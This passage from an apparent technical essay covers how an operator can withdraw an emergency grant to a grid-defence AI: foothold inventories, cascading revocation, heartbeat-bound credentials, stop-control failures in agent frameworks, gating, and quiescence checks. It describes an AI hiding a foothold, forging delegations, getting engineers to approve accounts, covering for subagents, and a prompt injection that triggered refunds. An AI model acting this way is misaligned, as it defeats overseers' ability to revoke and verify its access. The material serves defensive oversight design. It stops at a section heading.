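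These scenarios were artificial, and the developers have since released newer models, but the grid operator's situation is similar. An honest list of subagents and copies would name AIs that the operator may shut down, so the AI's answers about them may be its least reliable. It might report all 40 accounts correctly but leave out a subagent that had worked well with it. If the finding about people carries over, it might also protect an engineer who had approved something improperly.

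Training can also change which kinds of misbehaviour an AI shows without much changing the overall rate. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour was 16.3%, then 17.5%, then 15.1%. But copying the other AI fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This is weak evidence about larger models, but it suggests that overseers shouldn't take a fall in visible misbehaviour as proof that an AI has become more honest.

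### What a list from the AI is worth

The main argument for asking the AI to list its footholds is that it saves time and money. In their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to understand roughly a week of agent activity, and they weren't trying to list footholds. A cooperative AI could list the ones it remembers in minutes, including some that appear in none of the operator's logs, such as a free storage account or a supplier's promise to restore access after a phone call. Engineers can then check each item directly, which is much quicker than searching for it.

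But the operator cannot tell from the list whether it is complete. If the AI accurately reports 62 of the 63 leftovers, the operator can verify every entry and still have no sign of the missing one, which could be the signing key. An AI that wanted to keep one foothold would have reason to report all the others honestly, because their accuracy might persuade the operator to stop looking.

An honest AI can also leave things out. It may no longer have its notes from the first day, or a subagent may have opened an account without reporting it. The operator can reduce this problem by asking the AI to list its footholds every few hours during the grant and saving each list in append-only storage. If an item appears at hour 20 but is missing at hour 72, the operator should ask why. The operator should also question the subagents separately, before telling any of them what investigators have found.

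The operator should use the AI's answers to add to its search, never to shorten it. If the AI says it created nothing at a supplier, the operator should still ask the supplier. The operator should also check each item the AI lists before deleting it, because the AI could mistake one of the control room's older accounts for its own.

### Measuring omissions with planted items

The operator can test how much the AI leaves out of its list by checking the list for items the operator can independently prove exist. During the emergency, several engineers could make ordinary requests that each require the AI to create an account, and record those accounts where the AI can't see them. After hour 72, they would check how many of the accounts appear in the AI's list.

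Suppose the AI lists 17 of 20 test accounts, or 85%, along with 34 other accounts. If it reported the others at the same rate, there are 34 ÷ 0.85 = 40 of them, and six are missing from the list. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 test accounts. The true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%, which would mean between 35 and 55 other accounts.

A perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. An AI that omits 14% of its accounts at random would still report all 20 test accounts about one time in 20. The table shows the highest omission rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, by that same standard:

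| Test items, all reported | Omission rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Creating 300 test accounts in the middle of an attack would be impractical, so most of this testing has to happen in rehearsals. The test accounts also give real access, so the engineers must close them afterwards. Giving them no permissions would make them safer but easier to recognise as tests.

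The test's main limit is that the AI may be able to tell which accounts are tests. If it can, it can report all of them and hide others, and the perfect score will mean nothing. It may not even need to identify them, because the engineers asked for those accounts. The AI therefore knows that someone else is aware of them and has little reason to leave them out. As a result, the test detects accidental omissions much better than deliberate concealment.

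Real footholds can make better test items. If analysts find an unreported account in an outside log, they can keep the discovery secret and see whether the AI mentions it. The AI has no artificial request to recognise, and an omission would be more revealing. But the AI may guess which footholds the analysts are likely to find and report only those.

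## Revoking accounts and credentials without cutting off legitimate users

Once the grid operator has compiled a list of accounts from its own searches and the AI's answers, it can start closing them. Each account may have several credentials, and some take much longer to cancel than others. Many of the accounts have legitimate users, who should keep their access when the AI loses its own.

### What the operator can cancel at once

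Cancelling a credential takes effect immediately only if the system that accepts it checks an up-to-date record. Passwords are easy to cancel because the system compares each login with its own stored record, which an administrator can change. An API key, a long string that a program sends with every request, usually works the same way. When the issuing service deletes the key, every copy stops working.

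An access token is a temporary pass that a program receives after logging in. Many systems check only its signature and expiry time, so they accept it until it expires, even if the issuer has cancelled it. The program may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular machine or person. With federated trust, the operator accepts logins that another organisation, such as a partner utility, has checked.

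| Credential | How the operator cancels it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Changes it or disables the account | Open sessions, and keys or tokens created during them |
| API key | Deletes it at the service that issued it | Other keys and accounts that somebody created with it |
| Access token | Cancels it at the issuer, or waits for it to expire | The token itself, on systems that don't ask the issuer |
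| Refresh token | Cancels it at the issuer | Access tokens already obtained with it, until they expire |
| Certificate | Has the issuer list it as cancelled | The certificate itself, on systems that don't read the current list |
| Federated trust | Deletes the setting that accepts the partner's logins | Open sessions, and local accounts made for the partner's users |

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. A longer-lived certificate cancelled through a published list can keep working in some places for hours or days. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that even a 60-second delay in revocation could let an agent making 100 calls a second make about 6,000 unauthorised ones.

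Derived credentials are the larger problem. If the AI logged in with a password and created an API key, the key still works after the password is changed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that cancelling a token can leave derived credentials, stored permission decisions and already accepted work untouched. The operator has to find the derived credentials by tracing what each credential was used to create, then cancel each one separately.

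Limiting expiry times in advance can avoid some of the work of revoking credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can delegate only a subset of its own permissions, and the delegated permissions cannot expire later than the agent's own. If every system on the grid had applied that rule, any credential derived from the emergency grant would have stopped working by hour 72. The rule would not cover an account on a supplier's website or a password the AI had merely read.

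Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already offers something like a small emergency grant. A customer can give a supplier access to its systems for an approved period, after which the access ends automatically. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, the customer can also end it early, but doing so interrupts any work in progress. Customers cannot revoke access they approved while logged in as the root user, the owner who has full control of the account. The operator should check for exceptions like this before the crisis, because a manager in a hurry might well use the most powerful login available.

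### Cascading revocation

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, an experimental IBM database, handled the problem of derived access. A user who created a table could let others read or change it, and could also let them pass those rights on. If the creator later withdrew a grant, the database had to end up as if the grant had never been made. Anything that depended on that grant alone disappeared with it, which later researchers call cascading revocation. A user who had the same right from an independent source kept it.

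Like accounts that renew each other's credentials, two users could try to keep a right by granting it to each other. System R prevented this by recording the time of every grant. A grant survived only if the user who made it still held the right from an earlier grant. Suppose four things happen on the grid operator's network:

- In hour 5, the AI gives subagent 3 the right to change settings.
- In hour 10, subagent 3 passes the right to subagent 4.
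- In hour 15, subagent 4 grants it back to subagent 3.
- In hour 20, subagent 3 gives it to a service account.

When the operator withdraws the hour-5 grant, subagent 3 still appears to hold the right from hour 15. But a right received in hour 15 can't support a grant made in hour 10, so subagent 4 loses the right. The hour-15 grant depended on subagent 4's right, so it disappears too. Subagent 3 now has no source for the right, so the service account also loses it.

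System R's original mechanism had a flaw that Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. If a user made the same grant twice, the database kept only the earlier one. Suppose a shift supervisor receives a right under the emergency grant in hour 5 and uses it to approve a backup account in hour 10. In hour 15 the head of operations gives the supervisor the same right on ordinary authority, and in hour 20 the supervisor approves the account again. When the emergency grant ends, the hour-10 approval fails because the supervisor's remaining right dates from hour 15. The hour-20 approval is valid, but the database has discarded it as a duplicate, so the account wrongly loses access. Fagin's version keeps every grant as a separate record. The operator needs separate records too, because approving an account a second time is the normal way to give it independent support.

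Cascades can also remove too much. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give the example of an employee who is promoted and no longer needs some old rights. A cascade would delete every right the employee had granted to colleagues under them, and someone would have to reissue them all. They propose a second kind of revocation that removes only the named person's rights. That would suit an engineer who changes jobs after the crisis, but would be a poor way to end an emergency grant, because all 40 of the AI's service accounts would remain.

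### Accounts with two authorisations

The hardest accounts to deal with are those authorized under both the emergency grant and ordinary authority. Some of that ordinary authority may be the AI's own. Suppose the AI was allowed to create backup accounts before the crisis and will be allowed to again afterwards. System R's timestamp rule would leave in place every backup account it created during the emergency, because its right to create them predates the emergency grant.

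Griffiths and Wade proposed a way around this called a labelled grant. Anything a user passes on under a label depends only on grants with the same label. If the operator labels the emergency grant and requires the AI to use that label, the backup accounts lose their emergency approval at hour 72, whatever other powers the AI has. A separate, unlabelled approval from the head of operations would still stand. Labelling takes almost no effort, but the operator has to do it from hour 0.

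*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that work across several organisations. As in Choi and colleagues' work, arrows represent delegations, and an agent has authority as long as a valid route reaches it from a root. VERA allows several roots, and each organisation signs the delegations it makes. The arrows form a directed acyclic graph, in which no route leads back to its start, so VERA records repeated work as new events.

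Revocation then removes a single arrow, e, from the graph, G. The agents that lose authority are:

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here "reach" means everything a valid route leads to, so an agent loses its authority only if every valid route to it used the withdrawn arrow.

The same calculation works for accounts. Suppose the operator's overseers and its head of operations are both roots, and the record contains these delegations:

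1. Overseers → defensive AI (the emergency grant)
2. Defensive AI → subagent 7
3. Subagent 7 → maintenance account
4. Maintenance account → login at a supplier
5. Subagent 7 → backup account
6. Head of operations → backup account
7. Backup account → archive account

Before hour 72, valid routes reach all six holders. Without arrow 1, the only remaining routes start from the head of operations and lead to the backup and archive accounts. The other four holders therefore lose their authority. Two cruder methods give different results:

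| Holder | Withdraw arrow 1 only | Cut everything after arrow 1 | Cut everything after arrow 1, but only on the operator's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive AI | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Subagent 7 | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Maintenance account | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Supplier login | Loses | Loses | Keeps |
| Backup account | Keeps | Loses | Loses |
| Archive account | Keeps | Loses | Loses |

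The method in the last column fails because it stops the backups and still leaves the AI a way in through the supplier.

When an operator withdraws several arrows at once, the program has to remove all of them before it recalculates. Suppose the operator withdraws arrows 1 and 6 together after discovering that somebody forged the head of operations' approval. A program that examines each arrow separately will keep the backup account both times, because the other arrow still supports it. Combining the two results leaves the backup and archive accounts open without authority. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and combining separate results left at least one holder wrongly authorised in about 21% of them. An emergency grant will often end with several withdrawals at once, so this mistake is likely.

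### How good the evidence for VERA is

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of agent workflow and input, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then withdrew delegations from the recorded graphs. In 320 cases, the affected agent had another valid source of authority. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, while cutting everything downstream stopped it in all of them. In all 880 cases where authority had passed to another organisation, a cut limited to one organisation's systems missed that authority.

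These perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because each test uses VERA's own definition to determine the correct answer. The useful finding is that shared agents, those with several incoming arrows, are common enough for the choice of method to matter. The researchers chose the test workflows themselves, but they also extracted 47 graphs from 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of those graphs contained a shared agent. Most of the 47 contained loops, so the team could replay revocations on only 18.

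For a graph with 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took under half a second.

VERA's assumptions are less likely to hold after an emergency grant. It treats any single valid route as sufficient, so it would give the wrong answer for an account that requires two approvals together. Zhu and Wang handle this case by recording each combination of sources that would be enough. For example, an account might require either approval from the head of operations or the emergency grant plus approval from a safety officer. Once the grant ends, the safety officer's approval is not enough to keep the account valid.

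VERA also requires both sides to sign each delegation and assumes that no organisation will sign false evidence. An AI that could use the operator's evidence key might add a false delegation from the head of operations to any account it wanted to keep. VERA would then preserve that account because the graph would show a valid delegation. Finally, VERA determines who should lose access but relies on other software to deliver that decision to every system.

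### Cutting everything or preserving what has other support

The case for revoking every account the AI touched is that it is faster than choosing which to keep and can close routes that engineers have not found. No one has to decide which approvals are genuine, and a forged approval cannot keep an account open. Choosing takes longer because people must check the approvals used in the graph calculation, even if the calculation itself is perfect, and the AI may be able to open new routes in the meantime.

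However, closing all 40 accounts at hour 72 would take away the control room's backups and part of its view of the substations just after an attack on them. Engineers would then have to create replacements in a hurry, probably with broad permissions and poor records, making the inventory problem worse.

Much of this conflict disappears if the operator treats an account and its credential separately. The operator can change the backup account's password at once, so the AI can no longer log in with the old one, and give the new password to the control room. Backups are interrupted only until the backup software is updated. The argument for acting quickly therefore applies mainly to credentials, while the argument for continuity applies mainly to accounts. The operator still has to cancel open sessions and keys created with the old password, and make sure no other person or program can reset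 the new one.

The approval that keeps an account running also has to limit what the account may do. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared worker that keeps running after one of its two sources of authority is withdrawn could still use that source's authority. They require an explicit switch to a source that excludes the old one. For example, if the AI had given the backup account access to the password store but the head of operations had approved only backups, the account loses that access.

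The operator can suspend an account when nobody yet knows whether it is needed. Bertino and colleagues describe a block that makes an authorisation unusable without deleting it, so an administrator can restore it if the block was a mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly separates suspended accounts from retired ones and keeps the records of both. Suspension also helps identify an account's users. If the control room depends on the account, its staff will quickly report that their monitoring has stopped. But each suspended account needs a date for permanent closure, or a later administrator could restore the AI's access by lifting the block.

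The operator can also leave an account running with fewer permissions. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes what an agent's credential allows from what the agent may do at a given moment. After a security warning, the design can restrict one branch of the delegation graph while unrelated branches keep working. The monitoring account could keep reading sensor data but lose the ability to change settings. Khan and Syed support the design with formal properties and worked examples, but leave testing on a real system for later. The design refuses a request when it cannot get the security information it needs, so network problems could stop the monitoring.

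### When the AI arranges the second authorisation

Keeping accounts that have independent support gives the AI a way to retain access. Before hour 72, it could ask a busy engineer to approve an account as part of normal operations, either because it honestly thinks the account is useful or because it wants to keep access. The approval would be genuine in either case, and the graph would show two sources of support for the account.

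Checking the date of the approval helps only a little. An approval from before hour 0 cannot have come from the emergency powers, so it is good evidence for an old account that the AI took over. But all 40 service accounts were new, so none of them can have an approval that old. Rejecting every approval dated between hours 0 and 72 would amount to revoking all 40. The dates also have to come from a clock and a log that the AI could not change.

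*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that when an organisation withdraws a person's authority to approve things, approvals that person signed earlier stay valid but are flagged, and later ones fail. This is sensible when an engineer leaves the company. It is too lenient if the AI deceived the engineer in hour 30 and the operator noticed only in hour 60, because every approval signed in between would stand. In that case, the operator should date the withdrawal from when the deception may have begun.

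Requiring a person to approve each account is stronger. In *Agent Authenticator*, a component separate from the software that runs the agent shows a person a plain-language draft of the agent's mandate. The person signs it with a passkey, a login secret held on their own device, so a subagent could not produce the signature. However, the signature doesn't show that the person understood the request or knew of any reason to refuse it. If the AI supplied the description, the person may have approved a "backup account" without knowing it could also read passwords.

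*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend themselves, includes a formal proof that a subagent's permissions stay within bounds set by the agent at the top of its tree. The proof no longer applies once a person grants a new permission, so an AI that can persuade people can obtain permissions it could never have passed to its own subagents.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires that whoever issues a new grant is outside the control of whoever proposed it. Copies, subagents and aliases of the same AI do not count as independent issuers, and relabelling an old grant does not count as independent approval. Every active member of the old group of agents must stop before the new grant takes effect. The prototype reads a fixed list of who controls whom but does not verify that a caller is who it claims to be. On the grid, the independence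 requirement would prevent a copy of the AI at a partner utility from approving the backup account. A deceived engineer would still count as independent, because the AI doesn't formally control the engineer.

Dating and human approval don't fully resolve the objection, but together they can make the remaining risk fairly small. The operator should treat any approval from the 72 hours as a reason to keep a service running for a few days, not as permanent authority. It should immediately replace the credential and cut the permissions to what the service visibly needs. Someone who had no part in the original approval should then decide whether to keep the account, based on outside logs and conversations with its users rather than the AI's description.

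If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 40 accounts takes ten hours, which a small team can finish in a day. Reviewing 4,000 would take 1,000 hours, and reviewers would probably start approving everything. Limiting how many accounts the AI may create therefore also limits how many the operator must later trust without checking.

### Leases and heartbeat-bound credentials

The operator could avoid much of the search if access expired automatically. In computing, a lease is a right that lapses unless somebody renews it. If each of the AI's accounts had a one-hour lease and the operator stopped renewing them at hour 72, all of the accounts would lose access by hour 73, including any the operator had never found. This works only on systems that check the lease.

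*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) shows how to end all leases at once. The system numbers each version of its security policy. When administrators publish a new version, every existing lease ends, and each machine has to apply again under the new rules because approvals from earlier versions can't be reused. The grid operator could publish its ordinary policy as a new version at hour 72. Only accounts with support independent of the emergency grant would qualify for a new lease, and they could get one straight away.

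Most leases require the system to contact a central service, but Deochake's heartbeat-bound credentials are designed to work without doing so. A heartbeat is a short signed message stating the current time slot, which a parent agent sends out at regular intervals. Its subagents cannot make heartbeats themselves. Each time a subagent asks for access, it must present its own credential and a recent heartbeat. The receiving system checks both with keys it already holds and compares the time slot with its own clock. If the parent stops sending heartbeats, all its subagents soon lose access, and nobody has to find or contact them.

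The longest that access can outlive the parent is:

leftover access ≤ oldest heartbeat accepted + interval between heartbeats + clock error

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and gives a worst case of 40 seconds for agents to lose access, which implies that systems accept heartbeats up to about 30 seconds old. An ordinary one-hour token could last 90 times as long. In Deochake's own tests, all 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy lost access within the calculated limit. Forty seconds is still enough for 4,000 calls at the rate Parakhin assumes.

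Deochake mainly considers an operator who shuts the parent down, but after an emergency grant the defensive AI may return to ordinary duties and keep running. If it were the parent, it could send heartbeats to its 12 subagents indefinitely. The heartbeats for emergency access should therefore come from a separate service that the overseers control and switch off at hour 72. The limit also fails if somebody steals the heartbeat key, because the thief can keep producing new heartbeats. Deochake therefore keeps the key in secure hardware. Otherwise, the operator has to reach every system and cancel the key directly.

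The main drawback is that if the heartbeat service fails during the crisis, all the defending subagents would lose access within 40 seconds, because receiving systems cannot distinguish a failure from a revocation. A hostile AI would have a strong reason to attack the service, since disabling it could be easier than defeating 12 subagents separately. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes and allowing a grace period, and reports that such measures reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% even with extreme message loss. That figure covers lost messages but not a successful attack on the service itself, which could last for hours.

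A longer grace period keeps the defence running through a longer failure, but it also keeps withdrawn access working for the same extra time on any system the operator cannot reach. If the traffic filter can survive a four-hour outage, a subagent that copies its credential may be able to use it for four hours after the grant ends. No setting removes this trade-off for a system cut off from the network. Where the connection works, the operator can also cancel access directly instead of waiting for the lease to run out.

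The operator can at least choose how long access lasts after the last heartbeat for each task. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a system that refuses high-consequence actions when it can't get current revocation information, and requires a time limit on any stored copy. On the grid, permission to create accounts, read passwords and change substation settings should expire within a minute of the last heartbeat. The traffic filter could have four hours if its credential permits only filtering, because losing the filter during an attack might be worse than leaving it on too long.

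## Stopping subagents and work already in progress

At hour 72 the grid operator can stop the heartbeats, and every credential that depends on them will soon lapse. Some of the AI's work will carry on anyway, because it no longer needs a credential. A supplier may check a token when it accepts a reservation, for instance, and never check it again when it fulfils the reservation. Ending the AI's own process makes no difference to work that another program now holds:

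| Work left behind | Why it carries on | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | The queue has accepted it, and another program will act on it | A check on whatever that program tries to do |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler starts it at a set time, whether or not the AI is running | Disabling the schedule and refusing jobs it has already started |
| Webhook, an instruction to call a program when something happens | An outside event triggers it | Deleting the webhook and refusing late calls |
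| Reservation | The provider has already approved it | A second check when the provider fulfils it |
| Subagent at another provider | It runs on that provider's machines and may have started subagents of its own | Evidence from the provider that all of them have stopped |

The operator could ask every provider to cancel the AI's tasks. Many agents communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools, or through Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets them give each other tasks. Zhu and Wang point out that cancellation is only a request in both protocols. A2A requires only an attempt to cancel, and under MCP a task's status may change some time after the provider acknowledges the request. This is reasonable, since remote work may already be impossible to stop. But a "cancelled" reply doesn't show that the work has stopped, or that no part of it had already been delegated.

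### What agent software does when told to stop

Stop controls can fail even inside a single program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks (software libraries) for building agents: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Such frameworks let an operator cancel a run, set a time limit on it, or pause it until a person approves an action.

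For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal a failure and decided beforehand what would count as one. An "action" was a line added to a log, so its timing was easy to see. These tests used no language model, because a stop control should work regardless of the model's output.

| Control | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pause | No sensitive action until a person decides | In all five frameworks that ask before acting, an action running in parallel with the approval request went ahead during the pause |
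| Rejection | The rejected action does not happen | The parallel action had already happened |
| Resuming after approval | Finished work is not repeated | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action from before the pause; three other frameworks did not |
| Cancellation | Work in progress stops | In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the run appeared to be cancelled |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | Actions took effect late in three frameworks, and CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

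CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. Khan acknowledges that no vendor formally guarantees the behaviour in the middle column, but the controls' names and documentation lead operators to expect it.

The cancellation failures happen because a framework often runs a tool on a worker thread, a separate strand of the same program, that it cannot interrupt. When somebody cancels the run, the framework only stops waiting for the thread, so an email may still go out a moment after the operator sees that the run has ended. A tool written in an interruptible style stopped cleanly in three Python frameworks but not in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote one tool, and the overseers of an emergency grant are unlikely to know that.

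OpenAI's framework handles one such case better. Developers can't set its built-in time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so they discover the problem before the agent runs.

The approval failures happen because a framework can run several branches of a task in one step, and a pause stops only its own branch. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with a pause went ahead, but none of the 694 in later steps did. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the action finishes before the framework gives a reviewer the chance to reject it.

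### How often models trigger the approval gap

Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had often triggered the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went through during the approval pause. This happened in 133 of the 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

The action went through every time a model requested it in the same turn as a harmless lookup. This was almost inevitable because the test put the action on a branch parallel to the pause. The informative result is how often the models requested both in the same turn, which varied widely between models and tasks.

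The results were much more reassuring on ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, GPT-4o and a Claude model made 71 sets of requests that included a sensitive action, and none of those sets also included a harmless lookup. Khan calls the gap "latent". The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. This is only a habit, though, and GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 sets. When Khan wrote five tasks that each called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and telling the staff, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

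Defending a network is probably more like those five tasks than like customer service, since the AI may need to isolate a server, replace a key and warn the field crews all at once. A hostile AI could also provoke the failure. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's message, and GPT-4o obeyed it in 95 of 100 runs of the vulnerable form, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. These are not the strongest current models, and newer ones may plan differently.

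For the grid operator, the cancellation failures matter more than the approval gap. An emergency grant waives most approvals, so until ordinary rules return there are few approval pauses during which an action could go through. The operator relies on cancellation at hour 72, and there is some outside evidence that it fails in practice. Khan found 13 relevant public reports from users, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after someone cancelled it. None of the 13 describes an action going through during an approval pause, although users might not notice if one did.

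### A gate outside the agent's software

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which every tool must consult before it acts. The tool sends the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then checks in this order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the repeat.
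3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The first check is a fence, which operates at the system where an action takes effect and rejects actions that rely on withdrawn authority. A subagent may keep computing for hours after its run has ended, but the fence will reject whatever it submits. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the fence in place, no action went through during a pause. The fence also prevented the late and repeated actions in the other tests.

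The grid operator could register all the AI's emergency work as one run and cancel it at hour 72. Nobody would need to find the 12 subagents first, as long as their actions had to pass through the gate.

The design is most likely to fail at that condition, which security engineers call complete mediation, because a tool that a developer forgot to connect can act without going through the gate. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block every network destination except the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of an unrecorded action. Writes to shared files and messages between programs on the same machine need separate restrictions.

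An emergency grant makes this condition harder to meet than it was in Khan's tests. Khan assumes that nobody has tampered with the tools, but the operator's AI has administrator rights across the network and could remove the restrictions, perhaps just to finish a repair quickly. The gate therefore has to run on machines that the AI does not administer, and the substations should accept the AI's commands only through the gate. Even a small gate can contain bugs. Khan's randomised tests and formal checks found two in SoundGate, one of which could release the same action twice, and Khan fixed both.

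### Whether an emergency AI can wait for a gate

During an emergency grant, the operator can set the gate to release the AI's actions without approval. This avoids the delay that matters in an attack, which is waiting for a person. The gate still records each action, and the operator can still cut them all off at once.

The software check itself is fast. In 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, Khan measured a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3 milliseconds per write (an action that changes something). The episodes typically lasted more than 30 seconds, and the gate allowed all 20 legitimate writes. The test was small, but the delay would have to be hundreds of times longer to matter to an AI that spends seconds planning each step.

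The more dependable versions of the gate are slower. If the gate's decisions must survive a crash, it has to save them to disk before answering, which typically took 7 to 11 milliseconds on Khan's workstation. With three copies of the gate and a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds, the median rose to 21.5 milliseconds. An AI that takes 100 actions a second, one after another, has 10 milliseconds for each, so adding 10 milliseconds to each action would halve its speed.

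Few defensive measures come in such long, fast sequences. The main exception is the traffic filter, which may have to check thousands of messages a second. The AI could send each change in the filter's rules through the gate, and the filter could then apply those rules without sending each message through the gate. At hour 72 the operator would have to review the filter's existing rules, because cancelling the run prevents new changes but leaves the old ones in force.

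The risk that the gate becomes unavailable is a better objection to it than its speed. If the gate stops responding, the tools must stop acting, so it is as tempting a target as the heartbeat service. When Khan killed the main copy of a three-copy gate, another took over within 1.9 seconds. This is encouraging evidence that the gate can survive a crash, but it was a single test, and an attacker might disable all three copies. Letting the tools act whenever the gate doesn't respond would be worse, because disabling the gate would then remove the fence. The operator could instead keep a manual override at each substation for its own engineers.

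### The shared worker

One gate can protect the operator's own systems, but cloud companies, suppliers and partner utilities may also hold the AI's unfinished work. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to establish whether all of them have reached quiescence, the state in which no remaining path lets withdrawn authority cause a new effect. Their quiescence is "root-scoped", which means it covers only one original source of authority, such as the emergency grant, so work that rests on other sources can continue.

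They motivate the protocol with a worker that serves two sources of authority. On the grid, this could be a purchasing program at a cloud company that takes orders under both the emergency grant and the ordinary authority of the head of operations:

- In hour 71, the AI reserves a server with eight GPUs and leaves a message in the program's queue to confirm the reservation.
- At hour 72, the operator cancels the AI's task and receives a confirmation. It revokes the AI's token and sees the process end.
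- In hour 73, the purchasing program reads the message and rents the server.

Everything the operator observed at hour 72 was true, but the emergency grant still led to a new rental an hour later. Deleting the purchasing program would have prevented the rental, but it would also have stopped the orders that the head of operations needs. Leaving the program alone because it has a legitimate user lets the AI's message through, so the operator has to block that message while the program keeps working on ordinary orders.

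### The quiescence protocol, step by step

1. The operator retires the grant's epoch, a version number for its authority. A protected ledger records the change, and from then on nobody can issue or pass on authority under that epoch. The same entry fixes the list of systems the shutdown must cover and the list of messages already on their way between them.
2. The operator identifies the work that relies on the retired epoch. Work with independent support can switch to that support.
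3. Every system where an effect can occur installs a fence against the retired epoch.
4. The providers account for each message on the list.
5. Each provider signs a certificate that describes its fence, any work still open, and the messages it sent or received.
6. A checking program combines the certificates and gives a verdict.

Retiring the epoch isn't enough, because work that already has authority can still reach a provider before the fence is up. Suppose the operator retires the epoch at hour 72 and the cloud company installs its fence 40 seconds later. If the purchasing program confirms the server 20 seconds after the retirement, the rental stands, but the company must issue a receipt for it. If the program tries 50 seconds after the retirement, the fence blocks it. Each provider uses its own log to decide which came first, so the clocks at different companies don't have to agree.

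The switch in step 2 is useful for the subagents with half-finished repairs, because stopping one midway through a software update could leave a substation server unusable. An engineer with ordinary authority can take responsibility for the rest of the update, and the subagent can then finish it under that authority. Zhu and Wang require the remaining operation to stay exactly the same, so the subagent can't use the new approval to do anything broader.

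Messages need their own step because two providers can both truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang take this point from research, going back to 1980, on how to tell when a computation spread over several machines has finished. Their protocol gives each message a unique identifier and requires that a listed system accept it, a fence refuse it, or it expire under an enforced deadline. Matching the totals would not be enough, because if one message disappeared and the log counted another twice, the totals would agree and the missing message could still arrive.

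### Three verdicts, and providers that reveal nothing

The checking program can return three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every system on the list has a working fence, and the certificates account for all the relevant work and messages.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a job that is still open.
- **Indeterminate:** nothing shows a specific problem, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

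If one provider reports an open job and another doesn't reply, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the missing reply doesn't make the open job harmless. Waiting longer doesn't make an indeterminate verdict positive. This strictness could frustrate an operator that wants to close the incident, but if it treated silence as success, it would be most likely to miss the footholds it knew least about.

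Some providers offer no way to list the AI's remaining work, block it or confirm that it has expired. Zhu and Wang prove that the evidence from such a provider can never justify a verdict of "quiescent", meaning that none of the AI's work remains there. The provider might hold nothing from the AI, or it might hold one delayed instruction that will take effect next week, and a checker would receive the same evidence in either case. If the checker reports "quiescent" on that evidence, it will be wrong whenever the instruction exists, but if it never does, it will miss the cases where nothing remains. More computing power or a cleverer checker would not help, because the evidence doesn't show whether an instruction remains.

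Many suppliers would be opaque in this sense, and so would a partner utility that runs a copy of the AI and shares no records. The operator can still protect its own substations, because the fences there will block late instructions from any source. But it can't certify that the supplier's leftover work will have no effect elsewhere. To avoid this, the operator could let the AI delegate only to providers that have already agreed to install a fence and report on it. In a severe attack, the AI may need a supplier that hasn't agreed. The overseers should then at least record that they will probably never get a positive verdict for that supplier.

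Even a positive verdict covers only the systems on the list, and it doesn't undo anything. The rental that went through before the cloud company's fence took effect would remain valid, and somebody would have to cancel it separately.

### How far the tests support the protocol

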